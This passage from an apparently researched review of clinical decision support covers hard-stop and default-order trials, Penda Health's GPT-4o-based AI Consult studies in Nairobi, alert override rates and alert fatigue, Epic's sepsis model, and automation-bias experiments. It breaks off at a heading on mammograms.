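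Four delays among 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%, which some people would accept to prevent serious bleeding. But the trial did not measure how many bleeds the block prevented, so nobody can weigh that benefit against the delays. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals take both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients. Neither the block nor the trial's main measure could identify the patients who had good reason to take both. Under the ten-minute rule, a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed was counted as having made the desired response. The block would have looked very successful to anyone who read only the headline percentages. The delays were found because people were also monitoring the patients.

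The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. A pharmacist can learn from the doctor that the patient has a lung infection that only this antibiotic treats, agree to the order, and suggest closer monitoring with blood tests, whereas the block used only the two drug names. In an editorial summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), David Bates called the trial a vivid example of the unintended consequences that had slowed the adoption of computerised ordering.

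Strom's group tested a softer intervention over much the same period and reported the results the same year in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alerts in this trial warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. The 1,963 clinicians received either the ordinary commercial alert, which needed no response, or a customised alert that they had to answer. The customised alert did no better, with clinicians holding back the drug after 25% of customised alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of ordinary ones (154 of 560).

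An alert that requires a response takes one click to answer, and clinicians can learn to click without reading it. The nearly hard stop took them more time and effort. That difference probably explains most of the contrast between the two trials, although the drugs and control groups also differed, and doctors may have been less worried about painkillers. Whatever the reason, the second trial's result fits poorly with the top row of Kwan's table, where requiring acknowledgement appears to help.

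The alert that was easy to dismiss changed nothing, while the one that was hard to dismiss changed a great deal, including the treatment of patients who should have had the drug. This is difficult for designers because making it harder to go ahead affects every doctor who meets the block, including those who are right. A block would work best where legitimate exceptions are very rare or can safely wait, and a hospital has to know which of these is true before switching it on.

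### Default orders

Few randomised trials have tested changes to defaults, which determine what happens when the doctor does nothing. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) trials*. Of these, 96 tested alerts, one tested a changed default order, and one tested software that removed choices. Much of the evidence on defaults therefore comes from before-and-after comparisons.

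Changing a default can have such a large effect that a weaker study design hardly matters. In *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (2016), Mitesh Patel and colleagues studied one such change across the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The health system added a "dispense as written" box to its prescription screen, with no alert. Doctors ticked the box if they wanted the brand-name drug; otherwise, the pharmacy received a prescription for the generic version. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4% almost immediately.

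Opioid painkillers are a harder test of defaults because the right number of tablets depends on the patient. Alexander Chiu and colleagues (2018) reported that when the default on surgeons' order screens at Yale changed from 30 tablets to 12, the median prescription after an operation fell from 30 to 20. Most surgeons evidently didn't just accept the new default, but it still reduced how much they prescribed.

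Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in two emergency departments, changing the default number of tablets at random every few weeks. Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each additional tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 tablets would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

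A default can influence doctors without blocking them, for several reasons. Changing it takes at least a few seconds, and a tired doctor at the end of a shift may not bother. Many doctors will also assume that a number already on the screen is what the hospital recommends, or at least what colleagues usually choose. A doctor who wants a different number may start from the default and adjust it too little. An alert, by contrast, has no effect unless someone reads it and acts on it.

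The contrast between generics and opioids suggests that defaults have the most influence over people who don't care or aren't thinking about the question. Most doctors have no view on whether a patient's statin carries a brand name, so nearly all of them accept the generic. They do have views on pain, so the opioid default only partly changed their prescribing. Doctors who have a reason to object to a default can still act on it immediately, whereas Strom's block hindered those who had good reasons.

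However, a default is safe only if it is right for patients whose doctors accept it without thinking. A wrong generic substitution rarely matters because both versions contain the same drug, but a prefilled potassium dose could kill a patient whose kidneys have failed, and the doctor most likely to sign it is one who hasn't checked. The default studies measured how many clinicians accepted a sensible default, and they provide almost no evidence of how many would catch a dangerous one.

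### AI Consult in Nairobi

Most of these trials tested fixed rules, which can cover only the situations someone wrote down in advance. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had reached the limits of such rules by 2020. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and see patients of all ages with almost any complaint. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that built-in reminders, along with other efforts to improve quality, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the reminders covered only some common conditions, and gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

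In 2024 Penda tried a large language model, the type of AI that underlies chatbots. Clinicians had to click a button to get its feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They often didn't act on correct advice. Earlier consultation programs had the same problem, though they required much more typing.

The second version, AI Consult, ran in the background instead. Whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sent the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and returned a colour. Green meant no concern. Yellow put a bell on the screen that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened an alert that interrupted the clinician, who could still overrule it.

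Much of the work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it embarrassing to take back. Early versions gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history so often that Penda loosened the threshold, but it kept red alerts for missing vital signs. In one fault found during testing, acknowledging a red alert set off another check, which could produce another red alert. The green tick was added late in the process because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

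In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics to receive AI Consult. The study covered almost 40,000 visits by 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the study's main seven weeks, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

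Those are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14, or 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues found a similar figure, 5.8 points, for decades of much simpler software, so AI Consult did not produce a far larger change in the average visit despite being far more capable. The measures differ, however, and the comparison understates what AI Consult achieved, because it covered nearly everything a primary care clinician does while a typical reminder covers one task.

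Even these figures call for caution. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. The raters judged written notes, so a clinician could score higher by documenting the same care better. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, much as MYCIN's judges had disagreed about acceptable treatment. But such random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

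The most useful finding for designers may be that, in the first month, clinicians with AI Consult ended 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. Penda found that the warnings were generally good but that clinicians often didn't act on them. So it made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote it, coached individuals, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20%, while it stayed around 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

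The software and the coaching improved together, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the warnings, and barely changed in the other group.

#### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether Penda's patients did better. The Gates Foundation paid for the study, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days,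 which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and unsuitable prescriptions.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's. The researchers put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

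The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but expecting so large a fall was optimistic. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever or a cough get better whatever the clinician does, so any tool has little room to improve outcomes. An expert panel again found better care in the notes, with higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But correct antibiotic use did not improve noticeably, and it should have been a good test of whether better notes meant better prescribing.

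Individual patients can still gain a great deal. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. The trial's fourteen days of follow-up may well be too short for such a case to count as a success, and a trial of this size includes too few such cases to change the average.

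The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

Agweyu and colleagues note that newer models would probably give better advice, and by late 2026 models are much stronger than GPT-4o. A stronger model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed. But more than nine in ten of these warnings were already sound, so wording them better could help only a little. More of the potential benefit was lost after the advice appeared on the screen, and the trial, unlike the earlier study, added no incentives for clinicians to act on it.

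### What trials are too small or too short to catch

Penda's two studies found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused serious harm. This is reassuring about common harms, but a trial that finds no cases among 4,693 patients could still miss a harm that affects as many as about one in 1,560. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean serious harm to about 250 patients a year. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events such as death and hospitalisation.

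Longer monitoring after a trial could partly fill the gap, but researchers rarely report it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 106 randomised trials and found only three that described ongoing checks on how the software performed. Kidney-injury alerts had spread widely before anyone ran a trial large enough to raise the question of whether they affected deaths.

A gradual loss of attention is even harder to detect. Doctors may read a new alert carefully in its first month and click past it by reflex in its twentieth, and most trials end well before then. The alert also competes for attention with every other alert in the record, so it may lead doctors to stop reading a warning about something else. Only six of the 106 trials mentioned whether other decision support was running at the same hospital, and 14 of the trials that tested alerts measured alert fatigue.

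Randomising patients instead of clinicians can completely hide alert fatigue. In the kidney-injury trial, the same doctors treated patients from both groups. If the pop-ups made a doctor less attentive, the usual-care patients were affected too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Randomising clinicians, as the Strom and Penda trials did, at least keeps those worn down by alerts in a separate group from the rest. At Penda, there was a hint of fatigue even within seven weeks of coaching. By the end, most clinicians were leaving fewer red warnings unresolved, but those who had left the most were slipping back.

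## Hospital records of overridden alerts

A trial of an alert usually ends within months, but an electronic health record can log every alert and the clinician's response for years. Researchers have been counting overrides in these logs since about 2000, and nearly all find that clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see.

*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reports that doctors at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, complained about useless drug alerts and admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading them. The book reprints a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, who found override rates of 49% to 96% in the published studies, but doctors overrode only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

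Later figures fall in the same range. Karen Nanji's group in Boston found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

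### Why a perfect doctor would override most alerts

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drug orders are hazardous, and the alert software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 18 of the 20 hazardous orders and 196 of the 980 safe ones. A doctor who overrode all 214 alerts without reading them would make the correct choice about 92% of the time.

Two doctors could each override 196 of those alerts in different ways. One reads them all, overrides the 196 wrong alerts and cancels the 18 hazardous orders. The other cancels 18 orders at random, which on average stops one or two hazardous ones. Both have an override rate of 92%, so a hospital can't tell from the rate alone which doctor it has. Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking an AI agent's actions.

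In the same example, a doctor would notice higher specificity more than higher sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch the last two hazardous orders, but 91% of the alerts would still be wrong. Raising the specificity to 95% instead would cut the false alerts from 196 to 49, so more than one alert in four would be right.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The hospital's other alerts were probably better, because the researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

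An override can therefore be good practice. Van der Sijs points out that following an alert can also be a mistake, as when a doctor cancels a sound order because of a bad alert. A log of overrides records this as a success because the doctor followed the alert.

### Judging the overrides

Someone has to read the patients' charts to tell good overrides from bad ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and describes the usual method. A team of doctors and pharmacists writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and experience, and reviewers check the overrides against them.

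In the studies O'Sullivan's team reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with one another, much more than MYCIN's judges had. But they were applying criteria their own team had set in advance, and another team might have chosen different ones.

Four studies by overlapping teams in Boston make the differences easier to interpret. The table uses the figures that Poly and colleagues collected.

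| Type of alert | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% appropriate | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | not listed | 27% | 87.5% |

Overrides of allergy alerts were nearly always reasonable, largely because allergy lists contain many errors. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston describes warnings about paracetamol for patients who had taken it six times during their last stay. Another says that opioids commonly cause itching, and that someone recorded this as an allergy long ago.

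For drug interaction alerts, the setting seems to matter most. The most common reason doctors give for overriding them is "will monitor". In intensive care that is probably true, since the patient is already on a heart monitor and has frequent blood tests. An outpatient goes home and is monitored only if somebody arranges it.

The share of kidney-alert overrides that were appropriate in Brigham's intensive care units rose from 27% to 87.5% after the hospital replaced its own record system with a commercial one. This was mainly because the alerts had become worse, not because doctors' judgement had improved. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that the new system issued alerts for intravenous electrolytes such as potassium in patients with poor kidney function. Most of those orders were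 for a single dose or followed the hospital's own protocol, so doctors were usually right to override the alerts.

### Tracing overrides to harm

Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review examined patient outcomes. The older studies in van der Sijs's review found injuries from drugs after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the injuries were preventable. One found preventable injuries after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

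The most detailed study followed patients in six of Brigham's intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. The patient received the drug after 1,636 overrides, and 56 of those led to a possible or definite injury. Injuries followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones.

That sixfold difference suggests that the pharmacists' judgments had some basis, but it probably overstates the harm done by bad overrides. Only four of the 56 injuries were definite. Most of the 56 were prolongations of the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that can warn of a fatal rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT reading when judging an override, and any later reading above 500 milliseconds counted as an injury. A patient who started close to 500 was therefore more likely both to have the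 override judged unwise and to exceed 500 afterwards, regardless of the drug's effect.

The two rates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved. This is possible because a drug that is worth its risk can still hurt the patient, and there were far more good overrides than bad ones.

In one life-threatening case, a patient arrived with a dangerously long QT interval of 535 milliseconds. A clinician overrode a warning against combining the sedating antidepressant trazodone with the patient's HIV drug, while the patient was also receiving an antipsychotic. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers called the link to the override only possible, because someone that ill might have had a cardiac arrest anyway.

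Injuries from overridden alerts are hard to find. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care identified only seven injuries. Nationally, though, even a low rate could mean many injuries. *The national cost of adverse drug events* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) estimates that clinicians in US hospitals inappropriately overrode 5.5 million alerts in 2014, leading to about 196,600 injuries and costing at least $871 million. These figures come from a model that scales up orders from Brigham alone and takes its other inputs from the literature, so they are at best a rough guide to the size of the problem.

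In the same model, staff spend 175,000 hours a year answering 78.8 million alerts, or about eight seconds on each. That time is valued at $16.9 million, much less than the cost of the injuries. The estimate excludes anything a doctor forgets because of the interruption and any effect on how carefully the doctor reads the next alert.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Most writers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a clinician gets too much information at once and lacks the time or attention to find what matters. In desensitisation, a clinician responds less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts to reduce overload,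 and retire old alerts or change how they look to reduce desensitisation.

Ancker's team tested both ideas on records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. They had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so workload didn't seem to affect acceptance.

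To test for desensitisation, the team tracked how often clinicians accepted six new reminders, starting from the month each first appeared. If clinicians were getting used to the reminders, acceptance should have started high and then dropped, but it didn't.

The evidence for overload is weaker than it looks. A reminder about an overdue test may keep coming back until someone orders the test, so a clinician who ignores reminders will get more of them per visit, and more repeats. Ignoring reminders could therefore cause overload as well as result from it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, when overload should have made them accept fewer.

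The desensitisation test is also limited, because these clinics had used the same record system since 2003 and many of the clinicians may have learned to dismiss pop-ups long before the six new reminders arrived. Other researchers have seen responses decline. In a study cited by Ancker's team, the response rate to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At one Boston hospital in van der Sijs's review, the share of allergy alerts that were overridden rose from about half to three-quarters in five years, although growth in the number of alerts could also explain the increase.

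The drug alerts in New York were a very poor test of either mechanism. Physicians accepted about 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%, so fatigue could not lower acceptance much further.

This is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present, which was to use the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. This would be better than counting overrides, but it requires repeated chart review to judge whether responses were appropriate, which is slow.

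Override rates in Brigham's intensive care units indicate that clinicians were still telling some alerts from others. They overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. If they had been too worn out to tell alerts apart, the rates should have been similar. Design may explain part of the gap, because when Wong and colleagues examined the new system, its warnings for older patients came earlier in the ordering process and offered substitute drugs.

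Some clinicians have given up on alerts, and may not experience this as fatigue. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quotes an interviewee who says the hospital's alerts are so ineffective that staff don't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, uses "alert fatigue" for general practitioners' disregard of relevant or urgent alerts, and calls this "a chronic negligence". That wording blames the doctor, but if nine alerts in ten are wrong, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed them.

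### What redesign achieved

#### Sorting alerts by severity

The obvious fix is to tier alerts, interrupting doctors only for serious hazards and showing the rest less forcefully. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 0.99%.

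Warnings, the middle tier, accounted for about 37,000 of the 41,000 prescriptions stopped, and mandatory alerts for only 3,300. The 52,000 reminders had almost no effect, so the hospital could probably have dropped most of them with little loss. But the more forceful alerts also covered more serious problems, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to their force. They also don't show how many of the stopped prescriptions the patients needed. The hard-stop trial in Philadelphia ended because its alerts stopped prescriptions that patients needed.

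Merely labelling alerts by severity may backfire. When van der Sijs and colleagues added severity levels to the text of drug alerts in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That might be a good result if the extra overrides were of trivial alerts.

#### Using what the record already knows

A second approach is to check the patient's data before showing an alert. Van der Sijs gives the example of an interaction that matters only when a drug's level in the blood is high. If the laboratory has just reported a low level, the software can leave out the alert. For allergies, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses notes that a patient has tolerated a drug to find false alerts. This could remove the paracetamol warnings that annoyed the clinicians in Boston. But the method depends on accurate notes, and a record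 that lists a wrong allergy may contain other mistakes.

Brigham's old system went further with kidney function. It calculated how well the patient's kidneys were working, adjusted the default dose without any action from the doctor, and displayed a notice of the change. The commercial system that replaced it went back to a warning that the dose needed changing. The warning didn't include the new dose, so the doctor had to calculate it.

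#### Sending alerts to someone else

Many warnings don't need a doctor's attention while the doctor is writing an order. Van der Sijs suggests that a pharmacist or nurse could review some of them once a day, such as warnings about slowly rising creatinine or about patients who could switch from a drip to tablets. The pharmacist would discard the false alarms and bring the rest to the doctor with a proposal. Warnings about when to give a drug could go to the nurse who gives it.

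Having pharmacists filter alerts is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Filtering takes pharmacists' time, and those who read mostly false alarms can presumably tire of them too. The arrangement may also make doctors careless. According to van der Sijs, doctors override alerts partly because they trust the pharmacy to catch any mistake, sometimes when the pharmacy isn't checking.

#### Taking alerts away

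The best evidence about removing alerts comes from a change of software at Brigham that had the opposite effect. Staff had spent years removing alerts from the old system, and the switch undid most of that work. Wong and colleagues compared three months in 2011, before the switch, with three months in 2015, after it. The number of intensive care beds was almost the same, but overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, and the override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

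The percentages correspond to about 330 overridden interaction alerts in the earlier period and 4,600 in the later one. Doctors heeded about 120 alerts in the earlier period and 140 in the later one. The later period therefore had more than four thousand extra interruptions and perhaps twenty more changed orders, and nobody knows whether those changes helped. The comparison is a little unfair to the new system, because the old system's figures leave out its most serious alerts, which were hard stops, and alerts that needed no response.

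Wong's team also checked 43 cases in which patients had received both drugs despite a warning that the combination was contraindicated, and found no injuries. With so few cases, this doesn't rule out harm. A true injury rate of 6% would still produce no injuries in 43 cases about 7% of the time. In 2016 the hospital hid medium-severity interaction alerts from prescribers, which had made up about half of the overridden ones. The change came after the period studied, so the figures can't show whether it was safe.

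Choosing which alerts to remove is hard. Van der Sijs and colleagues asked hospital pharmacists and doctors from several specialties whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors frequently overrode. They concluded that there were few opportunities to do so. An alert that is useless to a kidney specialist may be new information to a surgeon, who would lose it if the hospital turned the alert off for everyone.

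Hospitals are also much better at adding alerts than at retiring them. The staff responsible for alerts at Brigham told Khan and Schnipper that people who worry about patient safety would rather have too many than too few. After an accident or a new regulation, an alert is easier to introduce than a better way of working. One committee member put it down partly to distrust of clinicians. Months can pass before anyone agrees to change an existing alert, and regular reviews have slipped. (Vendors have legal reasons of their own for keeping warnings.)

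Clinicians and the people who run the alerts disagree about what a good alert is. A member of the information systems team said that an alert accepted 20% of the time was doing really well. To a clinician, that alert wastes their time four times out of five. The clinicians interviewed may have been unusually annoyed, since Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians and got four positive replies before approaching others individually. But the people who run the alerts mostly confirmed the clinicians' complaints.

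### Alerts that malfunction unnoticed

An alert can also malfunction unnoticed, because a broken alert and an ignored one look much the same in the logs. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined six months of alerts in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

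The most overridden alert reminded staff to verify which drugs a new patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action on 299,523 of them. Doctors weren't neglecting the task, which they share with pharmacists. The alert interrupted them when they opened the page before the pharmacist had finished.

Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on the patient's general problem list, which might include an old diagnosis of depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Nurses also could not order the assessment from the alert itself. They overrode the alert 98% of the time, and some of those 138,720 overrides may have involved patients who needed help.

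Mayo's expert panel traced four of the eight most persistent alerts to regulatory requirements, such as documenting blood transfusions. These alerts were working as intended, and the hospital can't simply delete them, however often nurses dismiss them.

The hardest malfunction to anticipate involved an alert for patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no mistake in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19, which made a previously correct alert wrong even though nobody had changed it.

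Even Brigham's carefully pruned system had a fault of this sort. Wong and colleagues found that a warning about giving newborns an antibiotic together with calcium had been appearing in adult intensive care. Those overrides were at least recorded. An alert that stops appearing produces no overrides, so a hospital that monitors only its override rate may mistake the failure for an improvement.

### Epic's sepsis model

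The alerts described so far mostly follow rules that a person wrote. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, also sells a statistical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so an early warning could be very valuable. The model's first version used a formula with the same fixed weights at every hospital.

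Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, and about one flag in eight was correct. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

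A common overall measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, so its lowest result was worse than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's models did worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures, and that results varied widely between hospitals.

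Epic released a second version, a more flexible machine-learning model, in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own data. It is clearly better than the first, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. But most of the old complaint still applied, because the model had a low positive predictive value and produced a heavy load of alerts.

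A model with a high AUC can still produce poor alerts because the AUC, like sensitivity and specificity, does not account for how rare the condition is. The model also recalculates its score throughout the patient's stay. If researchers count only each patient's highest score, a patient who sets off twenty false alarms counts as one mistake, even though the nurse has to deal with all twenty.

The second version's inputs include the drugs and procedures a patient has received. If those include treatment for a suspected infection, the model may partly be detecting that a doctor is already worried. The score would then be accurate, but the warning would come too late to help. That would fit what a clinician at Brigham told Khan and Schnipper about the hospital's sepsis flag: "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

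## Experiments on how clinicians check a computer's advice

Clinicians who dismiss most of their alerts can also rely on a computer too much and make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Researchers call this automation bias. It produces commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, such as a false warning that leads them to withhold a safe drug, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the computer didn't flag it.

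Both errors are hard to spot in a hospital's alert logs. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and decide when the computer will be wrong, so they can count both.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

Many electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a computer-generated interpretation on the tracing. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had 30 residents read tracings with and without that interpretation. When the computer was right, seeing its interpretation raised the share of findings that residents got right from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 57% to 48%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

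The computer's influence is clearer in how often residents agreed with its wrong answer. They gave that answer 68% of the time when they could see it and 35% of the time when they couldn't. About half of the agreement among residents who saw the answer was therefore due to mistakes they would have made by themselves. Without an unaided group, researchers would have attributed those mistakes to the computer.

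A computer's wrong reading of an ECG can also change the treatment doctors choose without clearly changing their own interpretation of it. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents heard a short case, read one ECG and chose a treatment. Some of the ECGs carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading made no clear difference to the residents' own interpretations, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

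Even among residents who had read the tracing as ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the computer's reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. Seeing the same reading from the computer seems to have made them more willing to act on their mistake. The result comes from only one tracing, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a study that recorded only interpretations would have missed it.

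Similar errors reach patients in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined primary care records from a Swedish region and found that the software had wrongly diagnosed one of these irregular heart rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs to prevent blood clots.

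### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students worked through three cases with correct alerts, three with faulty alerts and three with none. When the alerts were faulty, the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead.

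The instructions said the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference. The reference contained enough information to identify every planted error.

| Software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
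| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without software, the students missed half of the dangerous drugs, so alerts had a lot of room to help. At the rates in the table, students would miss fewer dangerous prescriptions with alerts than without them if the alerts caught more than about 41% of them. Software can therefore be worth having even if people do worse whenever it is wrong. This calculation leaves out the safe drugs that patients would lose to false alerts, and it assumes that students would trust less reliable software just as much.

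Neither interruptions nor longer cases clearly changed how often students followed the faulty software. But without alerts, students did about as badly on short cases as on long ones, so the long cases may not have been much harder. The students also had little prescribing experience, and their mistakes would not harm anyone.

### Mammograms

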